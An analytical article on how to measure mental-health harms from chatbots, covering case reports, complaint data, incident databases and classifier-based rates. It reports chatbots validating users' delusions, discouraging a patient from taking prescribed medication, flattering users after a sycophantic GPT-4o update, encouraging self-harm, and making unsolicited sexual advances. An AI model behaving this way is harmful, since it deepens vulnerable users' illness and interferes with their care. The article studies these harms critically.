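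*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who had taken psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. Over the following week he slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length with ChatGPT, which affirmed his belief that he was having a spiritual awakening. In hospital he received an antipsychotic and help with sleep, and his care plan excluded the use of ChatGPT. He improved, but because the treatments overlapped, we can't tell from his improvement what the chatbot had contributed. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call the chatbot's contribution speculative.

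A third patient, a 13-year-old girl, had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot in the three months before she developed mania with delusions and hallucinations. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) lists several other possible contributors, including a family history of mood disorder, a probable viral infection and highly caffeinated energy drinks. The girl recovered within three weeks on medication, became depressed about two months after she first fell ill, and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder. The later depression makes an underlying illness more likely, although the chatbot could still have triggered the first episode or made it worse.

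Nobody could ethically have a user resume using a product to see whether psychosis returns. Checking whether a harm goes away after the user stops can mislead about whether the product caused it. A friendship that ended during months of heavy use does not resume when the user deletes the app, and someone attached to a companion product may feel worse for a while without it.

### A quarter of a million cases a year

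Because individual cases are so hard to interpret, it is tempting to count them. Suppose a chatbot has one billion adult users. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled studies of people aged 18 to 64 and arrived at 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. Rounding down to 25 gives:

1,000,000,000 × 25 / 100,000 = 250,000 new cases a year

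Even if the chatbot had no effect, about 250,000 users would therefore develop psychosis every year, or nearly 5,000 a week. Many of them would have used the chatbot in the week they fell ill.

Suppose the company hears of 500 users who became psychotic during the year, which is 0.2% of the number it should expect from coincidence. It cannot tell from this count whether the chatbot causes psychosis, because it does not know how many cases it never heard about. It could receive the same 500 reports whether the chatbot caused no cases or 25,000.

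Even a complete count would be hard to interpret. An extra 25,000 cases would raise the total by a tenth, to 275,000. That is well within the 95% confidence interval around the pooled estimate, which is 22.0 to 31.7 per 100,000, or 220,000 to 317,000 expected cases. The real uncertainty is larger. Jongsma and colleagues found that rates varied widely between places, that nearly four-fifths of the studies came from Europe, and that men had a rate 44% higher than women. For some diagnoses, registers covering a whole population gave much higher rates than studies that counted first contacts with a clinic. A chatbot's users are not a cross-section of any of these populations. To detect a 10% increase, researchers would have to count cases in the same way, over the same period, among similar people who do not use the chatbot.

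A count is more informative when it comes from a defined group and far exceeds the background rate. Among one million adult users of a companion product, about 250 new cases of psychosis would be expected each year. If hospital records showed 600, the company would need to explain the excess. The product might be causing psychosis, or it might be attracting people in the early stages of psychosis, who may be sleepless and isolated.

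If a harm hardly ever happens without the product, a few cases can be enough to suggest that the product caused them. Shah and Morrin mention an earlier report of a patient who became psychotic after taking bromide, reportedly at a chatbot's suggestion. Bromide poisoning is now so rare that coincidence is a poor explanation.

Case reports can also document a harm that doesn't depend on what caused the illness. In the emergency department, Shah and Morrin's patient refused the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed and said the chatbot's advice had influenced him. The transcript shows that ChatGPT discouraged him from taking it. This is evidence that the chatbot interfered with the treatment of his mania, whatever caused the mania itself.

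### Can the question itself do harm?

A list of symptoms might lead people to notice, or imagine, problems they would otherwise have ignored. This is hard to distinguish from better recall. The men who ticked so many adverse events after a month on placebo pills may have remembered more than the men who got an open question, or they may have been more suggestible, and the trial's results fit either explanation. Repeated questions did not seem to produce symptoms in the bipolar study, where twelve patients reported adverse effects in the first week and eight in the seventh, though Hanssen and colleagues allow that patients may have become reluctant to report them.

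The evidence does not support the more serious worry that asking people about suicide might give them the idea. In a 2009 survey, 65% of medical ethics committee members thought that taking part in suicide research would be bad for patients. But *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017), a meta-analysis of 13 articles, found no significant harmful effect of asking. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues, in *What's the harm in asking?*, reviewed 17 studies and pooled the eight that compared people who were asked with people who were not. They found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress, but wanted more randomised trials with a low risk of bias before treating the question as settled.

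Across 18 studies, *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) even found that suicidal thoughts declined slightly after people answered questions about suicide or saw related material. The decline was nearly twice as large in adolescents as in adults. Some of this may be ordinary recovery, since people who enter a study at a bad time tend to improve anyway. *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* describes a randomised trial of school screening by Gould and colleagues that avoids this problem. Students who had answered questions about suicide were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts than students who had not, and among those already at high risk, students who had answered the questions were less distressed. *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts*,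 from National Elf Service, reports that repeated screening had no apparent ill effect on children aged 8 to 12 either.

A company that surveyed its users regularly would ask far more often than a school does. Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023), in *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, prompted 82 people with recent suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt to answer questions on their phones four times a day for three weeks. Neither their suicidal thoughts nor their mood worsened over that time. Yet when 58 of them gave feedback at the end, 22% said the questions had worsened their mood and 18% said the questions had triggered suicidal thoughts. The researchers checked the ratings these people had given during the study and found no upward trend.

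This could be another case of misattribution, and it is unusually well documented because the same people supplied both the complaint and the record that does not support it. But a trend over three weeks would not reveal a brief spike after each set of questions, and only ten people had reported the triggering effect. People with post-traumatic stress disorder or more traits of borderline personality disorder were more likely to report it. Kivelä and colleagues also made a personal safety plan with every participant beforehand, which a company emailing a million users would not do.

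They excluded people with psychotic disorders, and the reviews cover suicide and self-harm, not delusions. In June, Dana was certain that a former colleague was sending her coded messages. Someone in that position could take a sudden question from a company about whether she feels watched as another coded message.

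## What do complaints, ratings and incident databases catch and miss?

A harmed user has to get through four steps before a company receives a complaint. Suppose half of harmed users notice the change, 40% of those link it to the chatbot, 20% of those know where to report it, and 10% of those go ahead:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.004, or 0.4%

Suppose that out of 10,000 people harmed by a chatbot, 5,000 notice a change, 2,000 blame the chatbot, 400 know where to report it, and 40 do. These figures are invented, and the resulting reporting rate of 0.4% is far below the roughly 6% estimated for drug reactions. But nearly every case can go unreported even if no single step is very unlikely.

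When a harm is delayed, the second step, linking it to the product, suffers most. Someone who stops sleeping in her first week with a new app will probably suspect the app. Dana's friends stopped inviting her months after she opened her account, and by then she could blame a break-up. If delay cuts the share who make the link from 40% to 5%, the same 10,000 harmed people send 5 reports instead of 40. A slow change is also harder to notice, but the last two steps hardly depend on when the harm began.

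Ranking harms by the number of complaints can therefore put them in the wrong order. Suppose a chatbot also sends 1,000 users a sudden, threatening message. 90% of them recognize it as a harm, and 90% of those blame the chatbot. If the last two steps are unchanged, the company gets 16 reports of threats and 5 of the slow harm, even though the slow harm affected ten times as many people.

Even professionals can fail to connect adverse events to a change in a product. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* reports that after the thyroid medicine Eltroxin was reformulated there in 2011, health workers began to hear of adverse events, mostly overactive and underactive thyroids. They did not attribute these to the new formulation because they did not know the medicine had changed.

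Surveys of consumer fraud provide real figures for roughly the last two steps, since most victims presumably knew that something had gone wrong and whom to blame. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used three surveys sponsored by the US Federal Trade Commission. Of the fraud victims in these surveys, 30% had complained to the seller or manufacturer, and fewer than 3% to any government body. The invented figure of 2% (20% × 10%) is therefore about right for complaints to a government but too low for complaints to a company. Replacing that 2% with 30% raises the overall capture rate to 6%.

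That may still be optimistic for psychological harm. Among people who never received what they had paid for, 43% complained to the seller or manufacturer, compared with 6% of those who bought a fraudulent computer repair. People can recognise a missing parcel much more easily than a useless repair, and they would probably find it harder still to recognise that their own beliefs had slowly grown stranger.

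### What sufferers and their families reported

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that people had sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. The researchers had excluded duplicates and responses with too little detail. Of the 185 accounts, 95 came from people who said a chatbot had harmed their own mental health and 90 from people close to someone affected, mostly parents, siblings, children and partners.

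Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each account, and a third rater settled disagreements. They coded delusions as present in 102 accounts (55.1%). Of these, 57% involved grandiose beliefs and 34% persecutory ones, and in almost half the chatbot had validated the beliefs. About a fifth of all the accounts mentioned a hospital admission, and four described a death by suicide. The raters often had little information. The pairs initially agreed about delusions in 71% of cases, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

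The 55.1% is a share of the people who found this group and filled in its form, so it doesn't show how common delusions are among chatbot users, or even among harmed users. Morrin and colleagues present their findings as a preliminary safety signal. The comparison between the two kinds of account is more useful.

| Coded as present | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) | Gap in percentage points |
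|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | 53.9 |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% | 37.9 |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% | 28.9 |
| First episode of a new mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% | 27.3 |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% | 13.8 |
| Hospital admission | 20.0% | 22.2% | 2.2 |

Morrin and colleagues raise two possible explanations for the gaps and do not choose between them. One is loss of insight, meaning that people do not recognise their illness as an illness, although their families do. The other is that relatives write in only about the worst or most conspicuous cases.

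If relatives were describing much sicker people, they would probably mention more hospital admissions, but the two groups' rates are nearly the same. Their rates of involuntary admission are also close, at 8.4% and 8.9%. This slightly favours the first explanation, though with groups this small the margin of error for the difference in admissions is about 12 points.

The relatives' form may also have widened the gaps. It included a direct question about whether the person had become isolated, and it listed isolation again among the harms relatives could tick. Coders found an earlier psychiatric diagnosis in 55% of first-hand accounts but only 9% of second-hand ones, because the relatives' form had no question about diagnoses. It had no question about insight either, so wording is a weaker explanation for the gap in insight.

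Eight people writing about themselves described a recovery, and no relative did. Relatives were much more likely to describe ongoing symptoms (24 accounts, against 6 first-hand). Some sufferers may be able to report a delusion only once they have begun to doubt it. If so, a company that accepts complaints only from account holders would hear of such cases late or not at all.

Relatives have their own weak step, since they must know about the conversations with the chatbot, and Sophie Rottenberg's parents did not.

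### Fewer than one complaint per million users

The FTC takes complaints about any company from anyone in the United States. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* reports that the agency received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in roughly a year to mid-2025, when the product had about 700 million weekly users worldwide. If 18% of those users were American, a commonly cited estimate, that is about 0.7 complaints per million American weekly users. The count includes complaints unrelated to psychological harm, such as some about cancelling a subscription and one from a user whose puppy fell ill after they followed ChatGPT's feeding advice.

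Several of the other complaints describe serious distress. A mother in Utah wrote that her son was having a delusional breakdown and that ChatGPT was telling him not to take his medication. She went to the FTC without first complaining to OpenAI because she could not find a contact number for the company. A user in Virginia had stayed awake for more than 24 hours, afraid of being assassinated.

In one complaint, someone in North Carolina accused an AI company of stealing more than 240 "intellectual property structures" and a "soulprint". The complaint ended with a request for help and the writer saying they felt very alone. A clerk sorting complaints by subject could easily file it under intellectual property. Nobody can diagnose the writer from a complaint, but an interviewer could have asked how they were sleeping and whether anyone else was worried about them.

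FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* counts about 200 complaints against major AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, in the database that the FTC shares with law enforcement. Many are about usage limits and a lack of customer service. In FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025), which reproduces the texts, one person alleges that ChatGPT made threats and produced images of an electric chair and a noose. The FTC doesn't respond to each complaint. It also removes names before releasing the complaints, so FedScoop could not check whether the stories were true.

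Nobody has measured the capture rate for complaints about chatbots, so using complaint counts to estimate how many people were harmed requires guessing that rate. If 20 complaints described real psychological harm, a capture rate of 0.4% would mean 5,000 people were harmed, while a rate of 4% would mean 500.

### From 8 incidents to 77

Incident databases collect news reports about AI going wrong. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched an OECD database for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or had failed to discourage them. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025.

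Most of these covered the same death, covered the lawsuit that followed it, or discussed the problem in general. After removing duplicates and general stories, the researchers were left with one individual case from 2024 and three from 2025.

A second source, the AI Incident Database, gave 2 matches and then 12. The researchers used a language model to count harms, and its total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because of two general entries. One was an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

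The number of entries in an incident database rises when more people use chatbots, when conversations do harm more often, or when harms are more likely to reach the news. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors. They estimated that conversations in which Americans sought support over suicide or self-harm grew from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The chatbot responded badly in an estimated 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the share that went badly would have fallen from 60% to 33%.

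On these figures, bad conversations increased 1.7-fold while entries in the OECD database increased almost tenfold, so entries per bad conversation rose nearly sixfold. Duplicates, lawsuits and press interest could explain this rise. Worse outcomes could too, because a bad reply followed by a death is much more likely to make the news than one the user ignored.

The estimates are shaky because the researchers applied OpenAI's figures about its own products to every other chatbot, including companion products, which may respond quite differently. Their model gives a 59% probability that risk per conversation fell while use grew and a 10% probability that the risk rose. The remaining 32% is unclassified.

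News coverage can raise the number of adverse reactions reported for a drug. In 2017 New Zealand moved 45,000 patients who took the antidepressant venlafaxine to a single generic version. In *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020) found that reports of adverse reactions rose from about 6 a month before any coverage to 26 a month after newspapers ran patients' stories. The number then fell, but it rose to 79 a month after four items on the main television news. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the broadcasts had mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month to 24.

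MacKrill and colleagues attribute the increase to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects develop them or blame the drug for ordinary symptoms. But news coverage can also help people whom the drug has harmed recognize the cause and find out where to report it. The reports alone can't show how much each contributed.

France had a larger wave of reports in 2017, after a new formula of the thyroid drug Levothyrox went on sale amid heavy publicity. Patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, and researchers found no pharmacological explanation.

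Popular chatbots are usually both new and in the news, which can also attract reports. *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* found that spontaneous reports in Germany often concerned drugs that were new or in the news.

### When users like the harmful answer

ChatGPT users can give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings work well for faults that users can see, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But they are poor at detecting harm from replies that users like.

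On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how users' approval misled the company at two points.

The first was training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a system scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

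The second was the decision to launch. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared the results with the old version's. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to weigh against the good ratings. It launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

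This is a company's account of its own mistake, but experiments show the same conflict between what users like and what is good for them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 AI models with people who gave advice. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than the people did. The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

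People who used the sycophantic chatbot were 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, were more inclined to use it again, and rated its answers more highly. In a 2025 preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues put the difference in rated quality at 9%.

The experiment measured people's intentions after one conversation about a fairly minor conflict, which is far less serious than psychosis. The 9% difference is also modest. But a company that chose between these two chatbots on ratings alone would choose the one that made users less willing to make up with their friends, and collecting more ratings would only make it more confident in that wrong choice.

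It is harder to say whether the April update caused lasting harm. Morrin and colleagues found that in the 86 support-group accounts that gave a date, harm mostly began between April and September 2025. They note that in April OpenAI also let ChatGPT remember past conversations, and that more people were using chatbots. The support group's form opened in August, which would favour recent cases. OpenAI withdrew the faulty version within about five days of first releasing it, so that version alone can hardly explain six months of cases.

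### Harms that nobody had thought to ask about

Volunteered reports arrive quickly. OpenAI finished releasing the April update on a Friday, watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and knew by Sunday that it had a problem. A follow-up study would barely have started recruiting by then. Reports also cost little to collect, since the people who send them do most of the work, and they can come from any user in any country.

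Complaints can also describe problems that no questionnaire covers. When OpenAI abruptly withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, someone complained to the FTC of shaking uncontrollably and being unable to eat anything but soup. The person also reported that a psychiatrist had to adjust their medication. A checklist about the effects of chatbot use would probably not have included the effects of losing access. FedScoop could not verify this complaint or the others, but one unverified report is enough to justify adding a survey question.

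Hundreds of users of the companion app Replika reported unsolicited sexual advances from the chatbot, according to Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Dangers of AI Chatbots* (2025). A survey designed around loneliness and dependence could easily have left this out.

Developers can turn such reports into tests. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, started with 18 reported cases of severe harm, three for each of six conditions, including psychosis, anorexia and suicide. For each case they recorded what the chatbot did and what happened to the person. They then varied the user's age, sex and income to produce 2,160 scenarios and ran these as conversations with four AI models. Another AI model classified 37% of the replies as making further harm more likely.

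The researchers designed every scenario to escalate, and the grading model saw each reply without the earlier conversation, so the 37% is not a rate of harm among real users. But the method needs only a few detailed reports, and it works even if nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

### Comparing reports with other reports

Drug regulators have a way to get more out of spontaneous reports when they don't know how many people took a drug. In a disproportionality analysis, they ask whether a particular problem makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. An invented example for chatbots would look like this:

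| | Reports of psychosis | All other reports | Total | Share that mention psychosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 | 3% |
| All other chatbots | 40 | 3,960 | 4,000 | 1% |

If the share of reports that mention psychosis is three times as high for chatbot A as for other chatbots, the proportional reporting ratio is 3. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio of at least 2, based on at least three cases, is a safety signal if chance is unlikely to explain it.

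This method cancels out some kinds of reporting bias. If chatbot A has twice as many users, or if its users complain twice as readily about everything, its row becomes 60 reports of psychosis out of 2,000, and the share is still 3%.

Biases that affect only one kind of complaint do not cancel out. If chatbot A raised its prices and received 2,000 extra complaints about billing, psychosis would fall to 1% of its reports and the signal would disappear. News coverage can have the opposite effect. In New Zealand, suicidal thoughts rose from about 7% of the monthly reports on the generic antidepressant to about 30% after television covered them. The pill had not changed, but regulators would have seen a strong signal. After a year of headlines about "AI psychosis", the same could happen with any well-known chatbot.

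For AI products, nobody outside the companies has the data to fill in the table. The FTC's 200 complaints are far too few, since 1% of them is only two. The support group collects only accounts of psychological harm, so it can't fill in the column for other reports. News databases mostly lack these too, because journalists don't write about problems like double charges. Each company has many complaints of every kind, but can fill in only its own row.

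To pool those complaints, companies would have to agree to share them and describe harms in the same terms, but researchers have no agreed list of harms. Companies would also need a way to recognise duplicates, as the OECD search shows, and a record of which version of the model each person had used. OpenAI made five major updates under the same name in GPT-4o's first year, and did not announce the sycophantic one prominently because it expected the change to be subtle.

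The support-group accounts allow a crude comparison between ChatGPT's share of reported harm and its share of use. ChatGPT appears in 68% of the accounts, and it received between about 60% and 75% of web traffic to the main AI chatbots over 2024 and 2025. So people reported harm from ChatGPT about as often as its popularity would predict. This is no evidence that ChatGPT is safe, because the two shares would also match if every chatbot caused psychosis at the same rate.

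## What do automated flags on conversations catch and miss?

Classifier flags avoid the steps where most complaints are lost, because the company already has the conversations. But how much the company learns depends on how accurately the classifier labels what people type.

### How a company turns conversations into a rate

To find out what share of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis, a developer has to define the category, have people label examples, run a classifier, check a sample of the results by hand, and decide what to count.

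The share of conversations that gets flagged depends largely on how the category is defined. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classified 2.9% of conversations with Claude as "affective", meaning that people came to it with emotional or psychological needs. An article from the University of Michigan describes another Anthropic analysis, in which about 6% of a million conversations asked for personal advice, including advice about careers and money. Both figures could be right because they count different things, but neither measures how often people were harmed.

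Comparing a classifier's labels with human labels shows how well it matches human judgement, but people also disagree with each other. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) had three members of their own team label each of 560 messages. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.61 among the raters and 0.57 between the classifier and the raters' majority label. For one category, whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, the classifier's agreement with the majority label was only 0.08.

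The classifier is now often a general-purpose language model with written instructions. Moore and colleagues had a Google model rate how well each message fitted a category on a scale from 0 to 10, using the three previous messages as context. For most categories they counted a score of 7 or more as a match, but for suicidal and violent thoughts they required at least 9. A higher cutoff produces fewer false flags but misses more real cases.

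Checking the results by hand is hard when a category is rare. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that three people labelled 100 conversations for the company's 2025 study and agreed with Claude on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time. In a random sample of conversations, a classifier that never marked anything as affective would be right 97% of the time. The 100 conversations were not a random sample, because they came from users who had agreed to share them, for example by submitting feedback.

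Finally, the developer can report a share of messages, conversations or users. The choice can change the figure severalfold.

### The rates that developers have published

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). They are small shares, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so they represent many people.

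| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users appear in more than one row. In the middle row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI says all these figures are initial estimates that may change materially.

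More than 170 clinicians helped with this work, and OpenAI reports that they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging whether the model's replies were acceptable, so their agreement doesn't show how reliably anyone can tell that a user has signs of psychosis. The post gives no sensitivity or specificity for the classifier and doesn't state whether OpenAI corrected the 0.07% for false flags.

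With the same weekly rate, the yearly rate could also be anywhere from 0.07%, if the same people show signs every week, to about 3.6% (52 × 0.07%), if different people do each week.

Most of these users also cannot be new cases of psychosis. At the rate used earlier, 25 new cases per 100,000 adults a year, 0.025% of users would develop psychosis in a year. Almost three times that many were flagged in a single week. Unless psychosis has become far more common among chatbot users, most of the 560,000 were already ill, had milder or passing signs, or were flagged by mistake. OpenAI's category includes milder signs, such as isolated delusions.

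OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, mentions new tests with simulated long conversations but gives no new rates.

Anthropic has published two large studies. The 2025 study started with about 4.5 million conversations from two weeks in April and found 131,484 affective conversations. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Anthropic chose not to examine delusions in this study. It also did not analyse individual users, so it could not tell whether someone who asked for comfort once kept coming back for it.

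The second study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for those that might distort what users believe, value or do. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a larger model rated the rest from none to severe on several scales.

- In 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, there was severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality. An example would be the chatbot confirming a delusion.
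- In about 1 in 300, the user seemed severely vulnerable, for instance because of an acute crisis.
- In 0.048%, the user appeared to have actually adopted a distorted belief.
- In 0.018%, the user appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the chatbot had drafted and then regretting it.

Sharma and colleagues' 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% are close but measure different things. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations and rated what the chatbot might do to someone's beliefs, while OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness.

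The line between "moderate" and "severe" is also uncertain. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this measure counts a moderate conversation rated as severe as a success. If there were five moderate conversations for every severe one, rating a tenth of the moderate ones as severe would inflate the severe count by half. Sharma and colleagues warn that their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

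### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week, and 700 of them (0.07%) show real signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose also that the company's classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, which would be very good.

The classifier flags 630 of the 700 and misses 70. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,300 users, which is about 1,000 people. The positive predictive value is therefore:

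630 / (630 + 999) = 39%

About six in ten flags are wrong because real cases are rare. OpenAI acknowledges this in a footnote to its October figures, comparing the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

If the company simply published the share of users it had flagged, it would report 0.163%, more than twice the true rate. The standard correction starts from where flags come from:

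flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.00163 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0007

This recovers the 0.07%, but only because we know the exact specificity. The table shows the result if the company has the same 1,629 flags but gets the specificity slightly wrong.

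| Specificity the company assumes | Estimated number of real cases |
|---|---|
| 99.95% | 1,260 |
| 99.9% (correct) | 700 |
| 99.85% | 140 |
| 99.8% | −410 |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point makes the estimated number of people negative. Errors in sensitivity affect the estimate much less. If the company assumed a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90%, its estimate would rise only from 700 to 790.

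The tests that developers and researchers run are far too small to measure specificity this precisely. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke) tested a monitor on 100 therapy conversations invented by clinicians. Specificity was high for all eight kinds of risk, while sensitivity ranged from 55% to 100%. But even if a monitor raises no false flags on 100 harmless conversations, its actual false-flag rate could be as high as 3%, which is over forty times the 0.07% in our example. A company would need to label about 380,000 harmless accounts to measure a false-flag rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points.

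Checking the flags is a much better use of reviewers' time. If they read 400 of the 1,629 flagged accounts and confirm 39%, the company can estimate that about 630 of its flags are right, give or take 80, without knowing the specificity. It still has to find the 70 people the classifier missed among 998,000 unflagged users, or about one in 14,000. If reviewers read 1,000 of those accounts at random, they have a 93% chance of finding none of them. They can improve their odds by reading accounts that scored just below the cutoff, and the company could interview a sample of unflagged users to find trouble that never appeared in the chats.

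The same arithmetic affects the published figures. If OpenAI's 0.07% is an uncorrected share of flagged users, a specificity of 99.93% would produce it without any real cases. False positives are unlikely to explain the whole figure, since some ChatGPT users certainly have psychosis, but how much they explain depends on the specificity, which OpenAI has not published.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. That interval accounts only for sampling error. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.02% of conversations, about two-fifths of the cases it counted would be false. The researchers consider 0.048% a likely lower bound because many users never tell the chatbot what they went on to believe or do. They are right that the classifier misses these cases, but the figure is a lower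 bound only if the missed cases outnumber the false ones.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

Moore and colleagues collected complete chat logs instead of looking for rare cases in a developer's traffic. They recruited people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, many of them through the Human Line Project, the support group whose members' accounts appear in the previous section. After they excluded logs without signs of delusion, 19 people's logs remained, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. About half the logs included pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

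The classifier flagged 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking. It also flagged users' messages that expressed suicidal or violent thoughts, and two researchers read every message flagged in these two categories. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal (85%) and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent (62%). False flags were a tiny fraction of all messages, but more than a third of the flags for violence were wrong, even though the logs came from people who had reported serious harm. Ordinary users presumably express violent thoughts less often, so the share of wrong flags would probably be higher among them.

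Moore and colleagues had trouble getting the classifier to distinguish roleplay from sincere statements, and they note that people may use euphemisms for suicide that it would miss. They advise using it only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to read.

They also warn against using their categories to separate delusional chats from others. The study had no comparison group, and some of what they coded also happens in harmless conversations. For example, the chatbots' messages were often flattering, but so are many replies to people who are well. To learn which patterns distinguish delusional chats, researchers would need logs from similar people who used chatbots just as heavily without coming to harm.

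The logs are much better evidence of what the chatbots did. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. Few users in a crisis could report this accurately from memory, and a relative might never have seen the conversation.

### What the words leave out

A conversation log rarely shows what happened after the chat. Sharma and colleagues could count a harmful outcome only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. A man who sends his ex-girlfriend a message the chatbot wrote, and regrets it the next morning, may have no reason to come back and say so. The study found no cases of users replacing their own moral judgements with the chatbot's, but the researchers point out that people might take years to notice they had done so.

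The figures also leave out users once they stop using the product, because someone who goes into hospital, moves to another chatbot or dies sends no more messages to flag. If the worst-affected users are the most likely to stop, the harm itself can lower the weekly rate.

In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin (2026) argues that we cannot reliably judge someone's mental state from a transcript, because one person may be agitated and fixed in a belief while another writes the same words calmly and remains open to doubt. He adds that psychiatrists' highest-risk patients are sometimes the ones who say least, while patients who are hard to follow and seem detached from reality may pose no danger to anyone.

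People can express positive emotions when they are unwell, and Anthropic's 2025 study shows how a classifier could miss this. The study found that users' messages became slightly more positive over the course of supportive conversations, which Anthropic called reassuring. But Anthropic had instructed the classifier to judge only the emotion expressed and ignore the subject, and gave "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a positive statement. A clinician might find sudden calm about death alarming. Anthropic acknowledges that it measured language, not emotional states, and that it can't tell whether any improvement lasted.

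Users rarely mention some harms in their conversations. Dana had no reason to tell the chatbot that her friends had stopped inviting her. The company could see from its records that she was chatting at three in the morning, but it would have to ask her, perhaps in a survey linked to those records, whether she was losing sleep or working a night shift.

### Judging months of conversation together

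Morrin argues mainly that harm often builds up over days or weeks without any single message looking unsafe. A user becomes more certain of a belief, sleeps less, sees fewer people and returns to the chatbot more often. He compares checking only for dangerous replies to running an alcohol programme only for people who already have jaundice.

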